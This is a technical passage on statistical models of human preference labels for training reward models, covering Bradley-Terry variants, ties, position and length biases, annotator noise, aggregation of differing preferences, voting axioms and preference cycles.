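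Ghafouri and colleagues consider two replies to their argument. The better one comes from random utility theory. On this view, an annotator who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and developers can reasonably train on it. They accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently, but object that the same 75% could come from someone with no preference who reacts to wording or position. The second reply is that Bradley-Terry with extra parameters for annotators and items could absorb such patterns. They agree that it could in principle, but argue that an answer carrying no information needs different treatment from one that holds only under a particular framing.

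The random-utility reply seems right for answers given purely at random, because the fitted gap goes to zero. It doesn't help when the annotator reacts to wording or position, because collecting more labels through the same interface only measures those reactions more precisely.

Swings on a 100-point scale may also exaggerate how unstable comparisons are, since a generous mood can raise both scores without changing which is higher. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them and by comparing them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for those built from ratings. The study measured agreement between experts, not whether each expert repeated their own judgements, but the result fits Christiano and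 colleagues' impression that people compare more consistently than they score.

### What to do with a tie

When an interface offers a tie, annotators use it. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), two annotators marked 10.0% and 11.3% of 150 pairs as ties. In the memory study, 148 of 821 judgements (18%) were ties. In that study's ordinary prompting condition, the rate ranged from 10% for pairs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21% for pairs written by GPT-5.2. The rate also depends on the judge, since the tie rates of Zhao and colleagues' experts ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

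Some interfaces don't allow ties. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that includes a tie with the eight-point scale used for Anthropic's early Claude models, which forced annotators to favour one response. He adds that almost everyone reduces the ratings to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

Two extensions of BT give ties a probability of their own. Write Δ for r(x,y) − r(x,y'). Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that an annotator declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold η:

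P(y wins) = σ(Δ − η)

P(y' wins) = σ(−Δ − η)

P(tie) = 1 − P(y wins) − P(y' wins)

Davidson's model of 1970 gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths. The probabilities of a win for y, a tie and a win for y' are in the ratio

exp(r(x,y)) : ν exp((r(x,y) + r(x,y'))/2) : exp(r(x,y'))

where ν sets how common ties are. Both models reduce to BT when η or ν is zero. As *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains, Davidson's version keeps Luce's axiom. The odds of a win against a loss are exp(Δ), just as in BT, so developers who delete the ties can fit the remaining choices with BT and get the right scores. Under Rao and Kupper's model, deleting ties exaggerates the gaps, because an annotator who sees a difference large enough to report is more likely than usual to favour the better response.

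Suppose the true gap is 2 and annotators call 20% of equally good pairs ties, which makes η 0.41 and ν 0.5. An ordinary BT fit then recovers these gaps:

| Treatment of ties | If Rao and Kupper are right | If Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Count each as half a win | 1.94 | 1.57 |
| Force a choice, and annotators guess | 1.94 | 1.57 |
| Force a choice, and annotators follow their slight impression | 2.00 | Not defined |

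The last row follows from Rao and Kupper's threshold, under which an annotator who says "tie" still has a faint impression that one response is better. If the interface makes them act on that impression, the choice probability is σ(Δ), which is plain BT, so forcing a choice does no harm. Forcing a choice shrinks the gap if annotators guess instead, and biases the scores if they fall back on position or length. Davidson's model doesn't include an impression behind a tie, so it makes no prediction about forced choices.

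*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard built on users' votes, counted a tie as half a win. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds both tie models to DPO, replacing their scores with the policy's log-ratios. Training on a tie then pulls the two responses' implicit rewards together. Under Davidson's model, the pull is half the difference between the predicted probabilities of a win and a loss, so it is zero when the rewards are equal.

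It isn't clear how much the choice of tie model matters in practice. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports better preference modelling when the likelihood includes ties, but also calls for datasets with ties labelled by people. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, tried four ways of handling ties and found that Davidson's model fitted worse, though his ties came from algorithms' test results, not human judgements. Zhao and colleagues scored their paintings with both Elo and Davidson's model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.995 when high-agreement ratings anchored the scale, but the scores diverged much more without the anchors.

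### Position, length and confidence

Wu recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people which was best. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In the BT model, this effect of position corresponds to a score difference of nearly 1.4.

Position may affect expert comparisons too. In Zhao and colleagues' study, individual experts chose painting A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. If the researchers assigned positions at random, an unbiased expert would have chosen A about half the time, and position A would have been worth at least 0.8 points for the expert at 70%. These are judgements of stockings and paintings, and the bias may be different when annotators read two long answers.

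A single extra term can represent an order effect. Davidson and Beaver proposed such a term in 1977, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026). If the interface shows y first, the preference probability becomes

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y') + γ)

where γ is the advantage of coming first. When y comes second, γ changes sign. Developers estimate γ along with the scores and leave it out when they use the reward.

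Randomising the order also helps, because neither response then benefits on average. But it doesn't fully replace the extra term. If the true gap is 2 and γ is 1, the better response wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. The average is 84%, so an ordinary fit gives a gap of 1.67 instead of 2.

The effect of length is harder to separate from an answer's score than the effect of order, because developers can change the order of two answers without changing the answers themselves. They can add λ times the difference in length to the score gap, and estimate λ as they would γ. But a reward model that takes the whole response as input can already represent length through r(x,y), so the choices don't determine how much of the effect of length to assign to λ. To separate the two, developers need an extra restriction, such as a single score for each chatbot on a leaderboard,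 or pairs of answers that say the same thing at different lengths. Even then, someone has to decide whether a longer answer won because it was padded or because it explained more.

The correlation between a reward model's scores and response length is not a reliable measure of annotators' preference for length. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found a correlation of 0.16 between reward and length. When he swapped the winner and loser in a random half of the pairs, the correlation rose to 0.39. The swapped labels contained no information about which responses annotators preferred, so this correlation must have come from the network and its training.

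The effect of a confident style is also hard to isolate, because confident answers may contain more specific claims. One case from Wu's choice-blindness study shows how confidence and specificity can be confused. A participant chose a heavily hedged explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed them the rejected answer, which stated flatly and wrongly that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate". Since they had just preferred the hedged answer, the case isn't evidence that confidence wins comparisons. Measuring that would require pairs of answers that make the same claims in more and less confident language.

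### A constant error rate

Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time corresponds to the likelihood

P(y ≻ y' | x) = (1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε/2

with ε = 0.1. Its main effect is on labels that contradict the model. If the reward model already favours the rejected response by 4 points, the ordinary BT update has size 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1 the size is 0.24, and at 8 points it is 0.006. The fit treats such a label as a probable slip and mostly ignores it. This helps if the label really is a slip, but if the reward model is badly wrong, it slows down the correction.

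The formula assumes that lapses are equally common on every pair and for every annotator, and that they favour neither side. Developers can estimate ε only from pairs with an obvious answer, because on close pairs a lapse looks like ordinary BT noise. The similarity study checked for lapses by showing annotators pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave these the maximum similarity rating in 46 of 48 cases and a 4 or higher in the other two, so outright lapses were rare among them.

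Wu also trained ordinary BT reward models, without a correction, on data with known proportions of randomly swapped labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell by half at 16% swaps for an 86-million-parameter model and at 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Under the BT formula, if every gap could adjust freely, about 10% swaps would halve a gap of 4, and 25% would halve a very small gap. The larger model's figure lies outside that range, perhaps because the gaps also depend on how the network was trained. Accuracy was a poor warning sign, since 10% swaps lowered it by less than one percentage point.

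A constant error rate is the wrong model if errors cluster on close pairs. Wu found that reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the labels of the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

### Margins from preference strength

When annotators say how strongly they prefer a response, developers can require a larger score gap for stronger preferences. The loss for a comparison becomes −log σ(Δ − m), where the margin m is bigger for "much better" than for "slightly better".

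This has the same form as the probability of a win in Rao and Kupper's model, with m in place of η. In their model, the two responses' probabilities of winning add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Forced choices have no ties, so training on them with a margin loss widens the gaps between scores. If 75% of annotators prefer y, ordinary BT gives a gap of 1.10, and a margin of 1 on every comparison raises it to 1.78. The scores may rank responses better, but applying σ to the gap no longer gives the preference probability.

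An ordered logit avoids the problem by giving each point on the scale its own probability. An annotator rates y "much better" with probability σ(Δ − c₂), and at least "slightly better" with probability σ(Δ − c₁), where c₂ is larger than c₁. Both methods assume that "much better" reflects a wider gap and not just a more emphatic annotator. The repeat rates in the memory study weakly support this assumption.

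The memory study simply dropped the ties and slight preferences and kept 291 strong ones. A logistic model of 12 features, such as the relevance of the memories an answer used, predicted held-out choices with 72.8% accuracy, against 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. The logistic model's accuracy may be close to the limit. If strong preferences repeat 73.9% of the time, even a perfect predictor of single choices would be right about 74% of the time if the uncertainty is concentrated in a few pairs, and 85% if it is spread evenly. But discarding slight preferences also discards many of the close comparisons that Sun and colleagues recommend for measuring gaps precisely.

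### Weighting annotators by reliability

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's contribution to the loss by a reliability score. The score would combine how often the person gives the same answer at different times, under different wordings and in different orders, and how consistent their answers to related questions are. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

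With twenty repeats, the estimate for an annotator who truly agrees with themselves 75% of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the weights will partly reflect luck. Weighting annotators also assumes that unreliability is a trait of the person. In Ghafouri and colleagues' model of the PluriHarms data, the inconsistency ratio varied more between harm themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008), which is a reason to check questions as well as people. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

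Weighting doesn't change what the model assumes about an unreliable annotator, so someone who clicks at random still pulls every gap towards zero, only less strongly. The alternative is to give each annotator a sensitivity k_a and set the preference probability to σ(k_a Δ). A random clicker then gets a sensitivity near zero, and their choices have almost no effect on the scores. Estimating k_a takes many judgements from each person and some overlap between them. Either approach also changes how much each person's opinions count. In PluriHarms, favouring annotators with low inconsistency ratios would raise the harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would produce a better reward model.

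### Scores with their own uncertainty

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. A language model reads one response and assigns a probability to each rating. If p(s|y) is the probability that y gets rating s, then

P(y ≻ y' | x) = Σ_s p(s|y) × (sum of p(s'|y') over all ratings s' below s)

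BT is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and every response's distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same width. If the widths can differ, some win rates that are impossible under BT become possible. Suppose y always gets a 5, while y' gets a 3 half the time and a 7 the other half, perhaps because its quality depends on how the annotator reads the question. Then y and y' beat each other equally often. A third response that always gets a 6 beats y every time but beats y' only half the time, whereas under BT it would have to beat both equally often.

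The learned widths should be interpreted with caution. The formula leaves out the probability that both responses get the same rating, so the two preference probabilities can add up to less than 1. Training also pushes the preferred response's distribution towards the top rating and the rejected one's towards the bottom. With one label per pair, a flexible enough network can end up putting nearly all the probability for each response on a single rating, just as BT score gaps can grow without limit. A wide distribution could mean that one annotator is inconsistent, that annotators disagree or that the network was trained on too little data.

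The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, against 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter BT reward model. The BT model scored higher on two of them, by 66.7% to 66.1% and by 68.3% to 63.9%. The two models started from different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing scores with distributions.

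## Many annotators: averaging different preferences

Even annotators who never slip or fall back on a habit can produce choices that BT cannot describe, if they want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by a score gap of 2, and the other 40% prefer B by a gap of 5. Each person follows BT exactly. People in the larger group choose A with probability σ(2), or 88.1%, and people in the smaller group choose it with probability σ(−5), or 0.7%. The preference probability for the whole population is

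0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531

A reward model fitted to everyone's choices therefore scores A above B by log(0.531/0.469), or 0.12. But the average of the individual gaps is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, which favours B.

The two results differ because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. Someone with a gap of 5 already chooses B 99.3% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. If the smaller group's gap were 50 instead of 5, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

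BT can reproduce any single preference probability, so the problem can't appear with only two responses. A third response, C, is a compromise that each group scores halfway between A and B.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (60%) | 88.1% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Smaller group (40%) | 0.7% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Everyone | 53.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

Each group ranks the responses consistently, but the majority preferences in the pooled data form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the responses almost identical scores.

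### Comparing one person's gap with another's

Averaging the gaps to get −0.8 counts one person's gap of 5 two and a half times as much as another person's gap of 2. Nothing in the BT model justifies this. Gaps measure value relative to noise, so a wide gap can mean that someone cares a lot or that they judge precisely. If the noise has a scale of 1 in the larger group and 0.2 in the smaller one, the differences in value are 2 and 1, and the average difference is 0.8 in favour of A.

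Even if developers measured how noisy each person's choices are, they would still have to choose a common unit for how much different people value an answer, because none exists. They could rescale each person's values to run from 0 to 1, or ignore strength of preference and give each person one vote, which favours A by 60 to 40. The pooled fit comes close to this vote when the gaps between people's values for the two answers are wide, and gives less weight to people whose gaps are narrow.

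### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as differences between annotators, the instructions an annotator was following, or momentary errors. They proved that a BT model fitted to the pooled labels ranks responses by average win rate, or Borda count.

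The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. It also assumes a small penalty on squared scores, which keeps the best-fitting scores finite. Uniform sampling isn't essential, because the earlier win-rate result holds whenever both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. A real reward model has limited data and shares its weights across prompts, so it follows the Borda ranking only approximately.

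If the hidden context fully determines an annotator's choices, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings. Someone who ranks a response last lowers its count by the same amount whether they find it slightly worse than the others or harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the answer's value by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. The mention raises the average value by 3.2, but the answer that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't.

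The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Random misjudgement could meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because opinions vary far more about the answer that mentions the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two rankings can differ even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair, and that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. They don't claim that average utility is always the better target, since a few people with extreme preferences could decide the outcome.

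Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport. Someone who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by reporting that B is worse than responses they actually like less.

Adding a near-duplicate response can also change which response ranks first. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer B to A, 70% prefer A to C, and 55% prefer B to C. B has the highest average win rate, at 57.5%, followed by A at 55%. Now add a paraphrase of C that does exactly as well as C against the others. A's average rises to 60% and B's falls to 56.7%, so A takes first place even though no annotator's preferences have changed. This couldn't happen if the pooled preferences followed BT. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by the share of the response space closest to it, so that two paraphrases together count about as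 much as one answer. This method still requires choosing how to measure closeness.

### Rewards that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that return a distribution of scores for each response. One version returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The other returns probabilities over a fixed set of scores, much like the ordinal reward model described earlier, except that it counts equal scores as half a win for each response. A wide distribution is meant to show that hidden context matters for that response.

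They tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. Training on both sets without indicating which criterion applied to each pair makes the criterion a hidden context. The researchers then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

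| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| BT | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| BT | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score distribution, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution alone made the model more vulnerable than BT. The improvement came from replacing each response's usual score with a very pessimistic one, which penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other.

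The normal version also detected the mixture. Differences between responses' mean scores accounted for 89% of the variance in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 77% on harmlessness alone and 53% on both. But the researchers already knew that this dataset mixed two instructions. The loss also treats the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both responses with the same tastes.

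### What one label per pair cannot reveal

A 60% preference can come from people who want different things or from people who want the same thing but often make mistakes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if each annotator gives only one anonymous label, developers can't tell these cases apart, no matter how many labels they collect.

Asking people the same question twice can separate them. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let m be one annotator's average answer over many repetitions. The product of two labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the probability of disagreement is half of 1 minus the average product. That average is the square of the mean of m for two different annotators, and the mean of m² for one annotator asked twice. Subtracting gives

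disagreement between two annotators − disagreement of one annotator with themselves = V/2

where V is the variance of m across annotators, or how much people persistently differ. The table shows three populations that all choose A 60% of the time.

| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with themselves | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 |
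| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 20% always pick A and 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 0.16 |

A developer might respond to the first population by averaging out the noise, and to the second by giving different users different answers. In the third, most people don't mind which answer they get. Letting annotators abstain would reveal this indifference directly. Repeated comparisons can't prove it, because a population with weak but varied preferences could also have a V of 0.16.

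The identity assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent apart from their stable preference. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are, which inflates V. Measuring V for a single pair also takes many labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels per question, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an option to abstain. Estimating the average V over a whole dataset takes far fewer labels per pair, because the identity also holds for averages over pairs. One repeat and one second opinion on each of several hundred pairs would be enough, and the repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for measuring reliability could also be used for this estimate.

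V doesn't show which groups exist or how each ranks the responses. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify annotator types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Suppose half the annotators rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone guessed. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B always comes second in the divided population but would come second only a third of the time if everyone guessed.

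*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough under certain structural conditions, in models where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the divided population, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, and two labels linked to the same annotator would reveal that pattern. The requirement for rankings of three therefore applies when the data do not link an annotator's separate choices. Many datasets could meet the weaker requirement of two linked comparisons if developers kept annotator identities.

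### How much utility the averaging can lose

Comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average utility, but a method might still come close to that utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far below the best average utility a method can fall. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses y over y' with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y'))). Here u is that user's utility, and κ sets how reliably people choose the response they value more and is the same for everyone. (The paper's symbol for κ is β, which this report uses for the KL weight.) A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 3 means that the policy's average utility might be only a third of the best achievable.

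If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ))

when there are many responses. The proof hides a valuable response among mediocre ones. Take κ = 5, and suppose 1% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99% value a at 0 and everything else at about 0.004. Every pair then splits exactly 50–50, so no method can tell a from the rest. Yet its average utility is 0.0100, against 0.0039 for the others, a ratio of 2.53.

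Nash learning, the preference game described earlier, achieves this minimum exactly. The proof bounds the logistic curve with a straight-line formula. At κ = 5, every user's preference probability satisfies

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 u(y) − 0.493 u(y')

The inequality still holds after averaging over users and responses. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with the highest-utility policy, so 1.25 times the equilibrium policy's average utility must be at least 0.493 times the best achievable. The best achievable average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 times the equilibrium policy's, which is again about 2.53 times.

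RLHF without a KL limit picks the response with the highest Borda count. The derivation of the bound for Borda uses the straight-line formula twice, so the bound is the square of the minimum.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, worst case | RLHF without a KL limit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
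| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst-case distortion for RLHF lies between the values in the two columns. When κ is large, it is at least about κ, roughly twice the figure for Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting, because the policy can give any probability to any response.

A limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't change the guarantee for Nash learning, but it can make RLHF far worse. Suppose κ is 10 and there are three responses. Out of every 5,000 users, 4,999 value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while one values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Then b beats c 0.0245% of the time, and a beats c only 0.0223% of the time. If almost every comparison includes c, the fitted reward ranks b above a. Now suppose the reference policy almost never writes c, and the KL limit stops training from changing that. The policy trained with RLHF then mostly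 writes b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, even though a has an average of 0.1. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 73% of the time, so its policy mostly writes a.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with κ. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the loss has no upper limit. However, the example works only if c appears in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as a or b, while the reference policy almost never produces it. Developers who sample pairs from the reference policy avoid that mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case, and know only the lower bound of about κ.

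All of these bounds assume that users' utilities share a scale, a zero point and a value of κ. Someone who rejects comparing one person's utility gaps with another's has no reason to accept the ratios. The zero point matters because adding 1 to every utility would bring most of the ratios close to 1. The guarantee for Nash learning also requires accurate pairwise probabilities, so it doesn't cover a game played with probabilities from a pooled BT fit.

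Within this framework, noise in people's choices is useful because it provides some information about how strongly they prefer one response to another. Under BT, people choose less consistently when the gap in value is narrower. If everyone always chose the response they valued more, however slightly, comparisons would contain no information about strength of preference. Borda's distortion would then be infinite, and the worst-case distortion of even the best randomised rule would grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

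### Voting axioms

Social choice theorists also judge a voting rule by whether it satisfies certain axioms, which don't require comparing utilities. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank one response above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if there is one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that BT can violate both axioms when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. Their proof covers a broad class of convex losses, so switching to another loss in that class doesn't help.

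The proof starts from three responses with two features, detail and accuracy. Response A has detail 2 and accuracy 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. Suppose 60% of annotators value detail and give accuracy three times as much weight, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% value accuracy but dislike detail twice as strongly, so they rank them C, B, A. The best BT weights are 0.27 for detail and zero for accuracy. Accuracy gets no weight even though everyone values it, because the accurate responses are also the detailed ones and detail alone accounts for the 60% majorities in the fit.

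Another response, D, has 0.02 less detail than C and 0.01 more accuracy. Every annotator prefers D to C, but the BT fit ranks D below C. This remains true even if developers include D in the comparisons and refit the weights, because C and D differ so little that comparing them barely affects the loss, and the other comparisons determine the weights.

The violation depends on the restriction to two weights. With a free score for each response, BT ranks by Borda count, which respects unanimity. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure result to reward models richer than linear ones. Ge and colleagues designed a linear rule that satisfies both axioms. It is based on the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by the number of rivals it beats by majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm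 that violates the two axioms less often than linear BT on synthetic and real preference data, including data with cycles.

Even when each response has its own free score, a BT fit can go against the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by majority. Suppose 55% of annotators rank A, B, C and 45% rank B, C, A. A is most annotators' first choice, but its average win rate is 55% and B's is 72.5%, so a BT fit puts B first. Whether that is a mistake depends on what developers want. No annotator ranks B last, while 45% rank A last. However, favouring broadly acceptable answers can also favour bland ones.

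### The reply that training data are binary

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well, even though it can violate these axioms, because developers usually collect one label for each pair, so every recorded preference probability is 0 or 1. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, a BT fit with free scores satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first. The Condorcet winner has won all its comparisons, so it has more wins than any other response and therefore gets the highest score.

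The proof applies to the labels in the dataset, where the "majority" for each pair is one person's choice. In the example with the 55% majority, suppose three random annotators each label one of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%. B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25%. The fit will identify the winner in the labels, but that is more often B than A, the population's majority choice. A network that learns from many similar prompts will also average their labels, which moves the result back towards the Borda ranking.

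The result shows that fitting a BT model to such labels introduces no new violations of these two axioms. But the result seems a weak explanation for RLHF's success, because a method can reproduce its labels and still misrepresent the population. A simpler explanation is that annotators largely agree on many of the tasks where RLHF has done well. When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, most reasonable voting rules select it.

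Xiao and colleagues also propose that developers with several labels per pair replace them with the majority label before fitting BT. If every annotator ranks all the responses and each response's score can vary independently, the fit then follows the Copeland rule and satisfies Pareto optimality and the majority axioms. But a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so the fitted rewards no longer reflect how divided the annotators were. Ge and colleagues show that with linear rewards, any rule that uses only majority labels can violate Pareto optimality.

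### Predicting split opinions

Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to test whether a reward model's probabilities match the division of opinion among annotators. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They also collected 25 quality ratings on each of 750 answers. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs they split almost evenly across every option on the scale.

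The researchers compared these judgements with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four language models acting as judges. All three correlated less well with the average human judgement when annotators disagreed or rated the answers as similar in quality. Part of that drop would occur even if the models were equally accurate everywhere, because answers with nearly the same average rating have little real variation to predict, and sampling error makes up more of the observed variation. With 25 annotators, the standard error of an even split is 10 percentage points. The tests also measured only correlation, so they don't show whether 60% of annotators prefer an answer when a model predicts that 60% will.

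In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read two responses and directly state the probability that a randomly chosen judge would prefer the second. In the most successful version, the reward for stating a probability p was 1 − (p − I)², where I is 1 if the judge chose the second response and 0 otherwise. If 60% of judges would choose the second response, the average reward is highest at p = 0.6, so the model can learn the split from one label per pair. The method doesn't assume BT.

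| Method | Typical error, Gemma 2 9B | Typical error, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the untrained model for a probability | 35 points | 43 points |
| Rescale the untrained model's probabilities | 29 points | 34 points |
| Train with the reward above | 28 points | 30 points |

The errors are root mean squares, in percentage points. Each target split came from only ten labels, which accounts for up to 16 points of error but not for most of what remains. On Gemma, training was barely better than rescaling, which fits a single number to the model's existing probabilities. Rescaling gave a slightly lower calibration error, 8.3 points against 8.8, but the trained model agreed with the majority verdict more often, 87% of the time against 81% for the rescaled model.

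Li and colleagues also compared ways of allocating 50,000 labels. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each did better than supervised training on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of covering more prompts.

The judges in these experiments were all one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to answer as randomly chosen personas. The trained Gemma model agreed with people's choices 73% of the time on PandaLM, a dataset with human labels, but that test uses only one verdict per pair, so it can't show whether the model predicts how people's choices split.

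## Preference cycles and the models that can represent them

A model can correctly predict how annotators split on every pair and still not identify a best response, because the majorities can form a cycle. The earlier example involved two groups who judged with some noise. Munos and colleagues give a simpler one without noise, in which three people each score three responses and, given any two, always choose the one they scored higher.

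| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1, 2, 3 |

People 1 and 3 prefer response 1 to response 2, people 2 and 3 prefer response 2 to response 3, and people 1 and 2 prefer response 3 to response 1. Each person's preferences are consistent, but every response loses to another by two votes to one.

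Anyone with a strict ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "1 beats 2", "2 beats 3" and "3 beats 1". The three preference probabilities therefore add up to between 1 and 2, so the weakest majority in a three-way cycle cannot exceed 2/3.

Munos and colleagues also use the same nine numbers to show that preferences between policies can form a cycle even when preferences between responses don't. Suppose each number is a response, and the higher number always wins. One policy produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another produces 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces 3, 5 or 7. Each policy beats the next in 5/9 of comparisons, and the third beats the first equally often. But the nine responses have a consistent ranking, which BT could describe almost exactly with large score gaps. A cycle among chatbots on a leaderboard is therefore not evidence of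 a cycle among responses.

### A mixture or a single answer

Munos and colleagues compare how RLHF and the preference game handle a cycle by imagining three groups, each with one firm preference and no other. Group 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, group 2 prefers 1 to 3, and group 3 prefers 3 to 2. When the groups are about equal in size, the majorities form a cycle. The table shows the results without a KL penalty, assuming annotators compare all pairs equally often.

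| Sizes of groups 1, 2, 3 | Reward-maximising policy | Equilibrium policy (responses 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | Always response 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 36%, 32%, 32% | Always response 2 | 32%, 32%, 36% |

A small change in the population switches the reward-maximising policy from one response to another but changes the equilibrium policy's probabilities by only a few percentage points. Munos and colleagues consider the equilibrium better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences.

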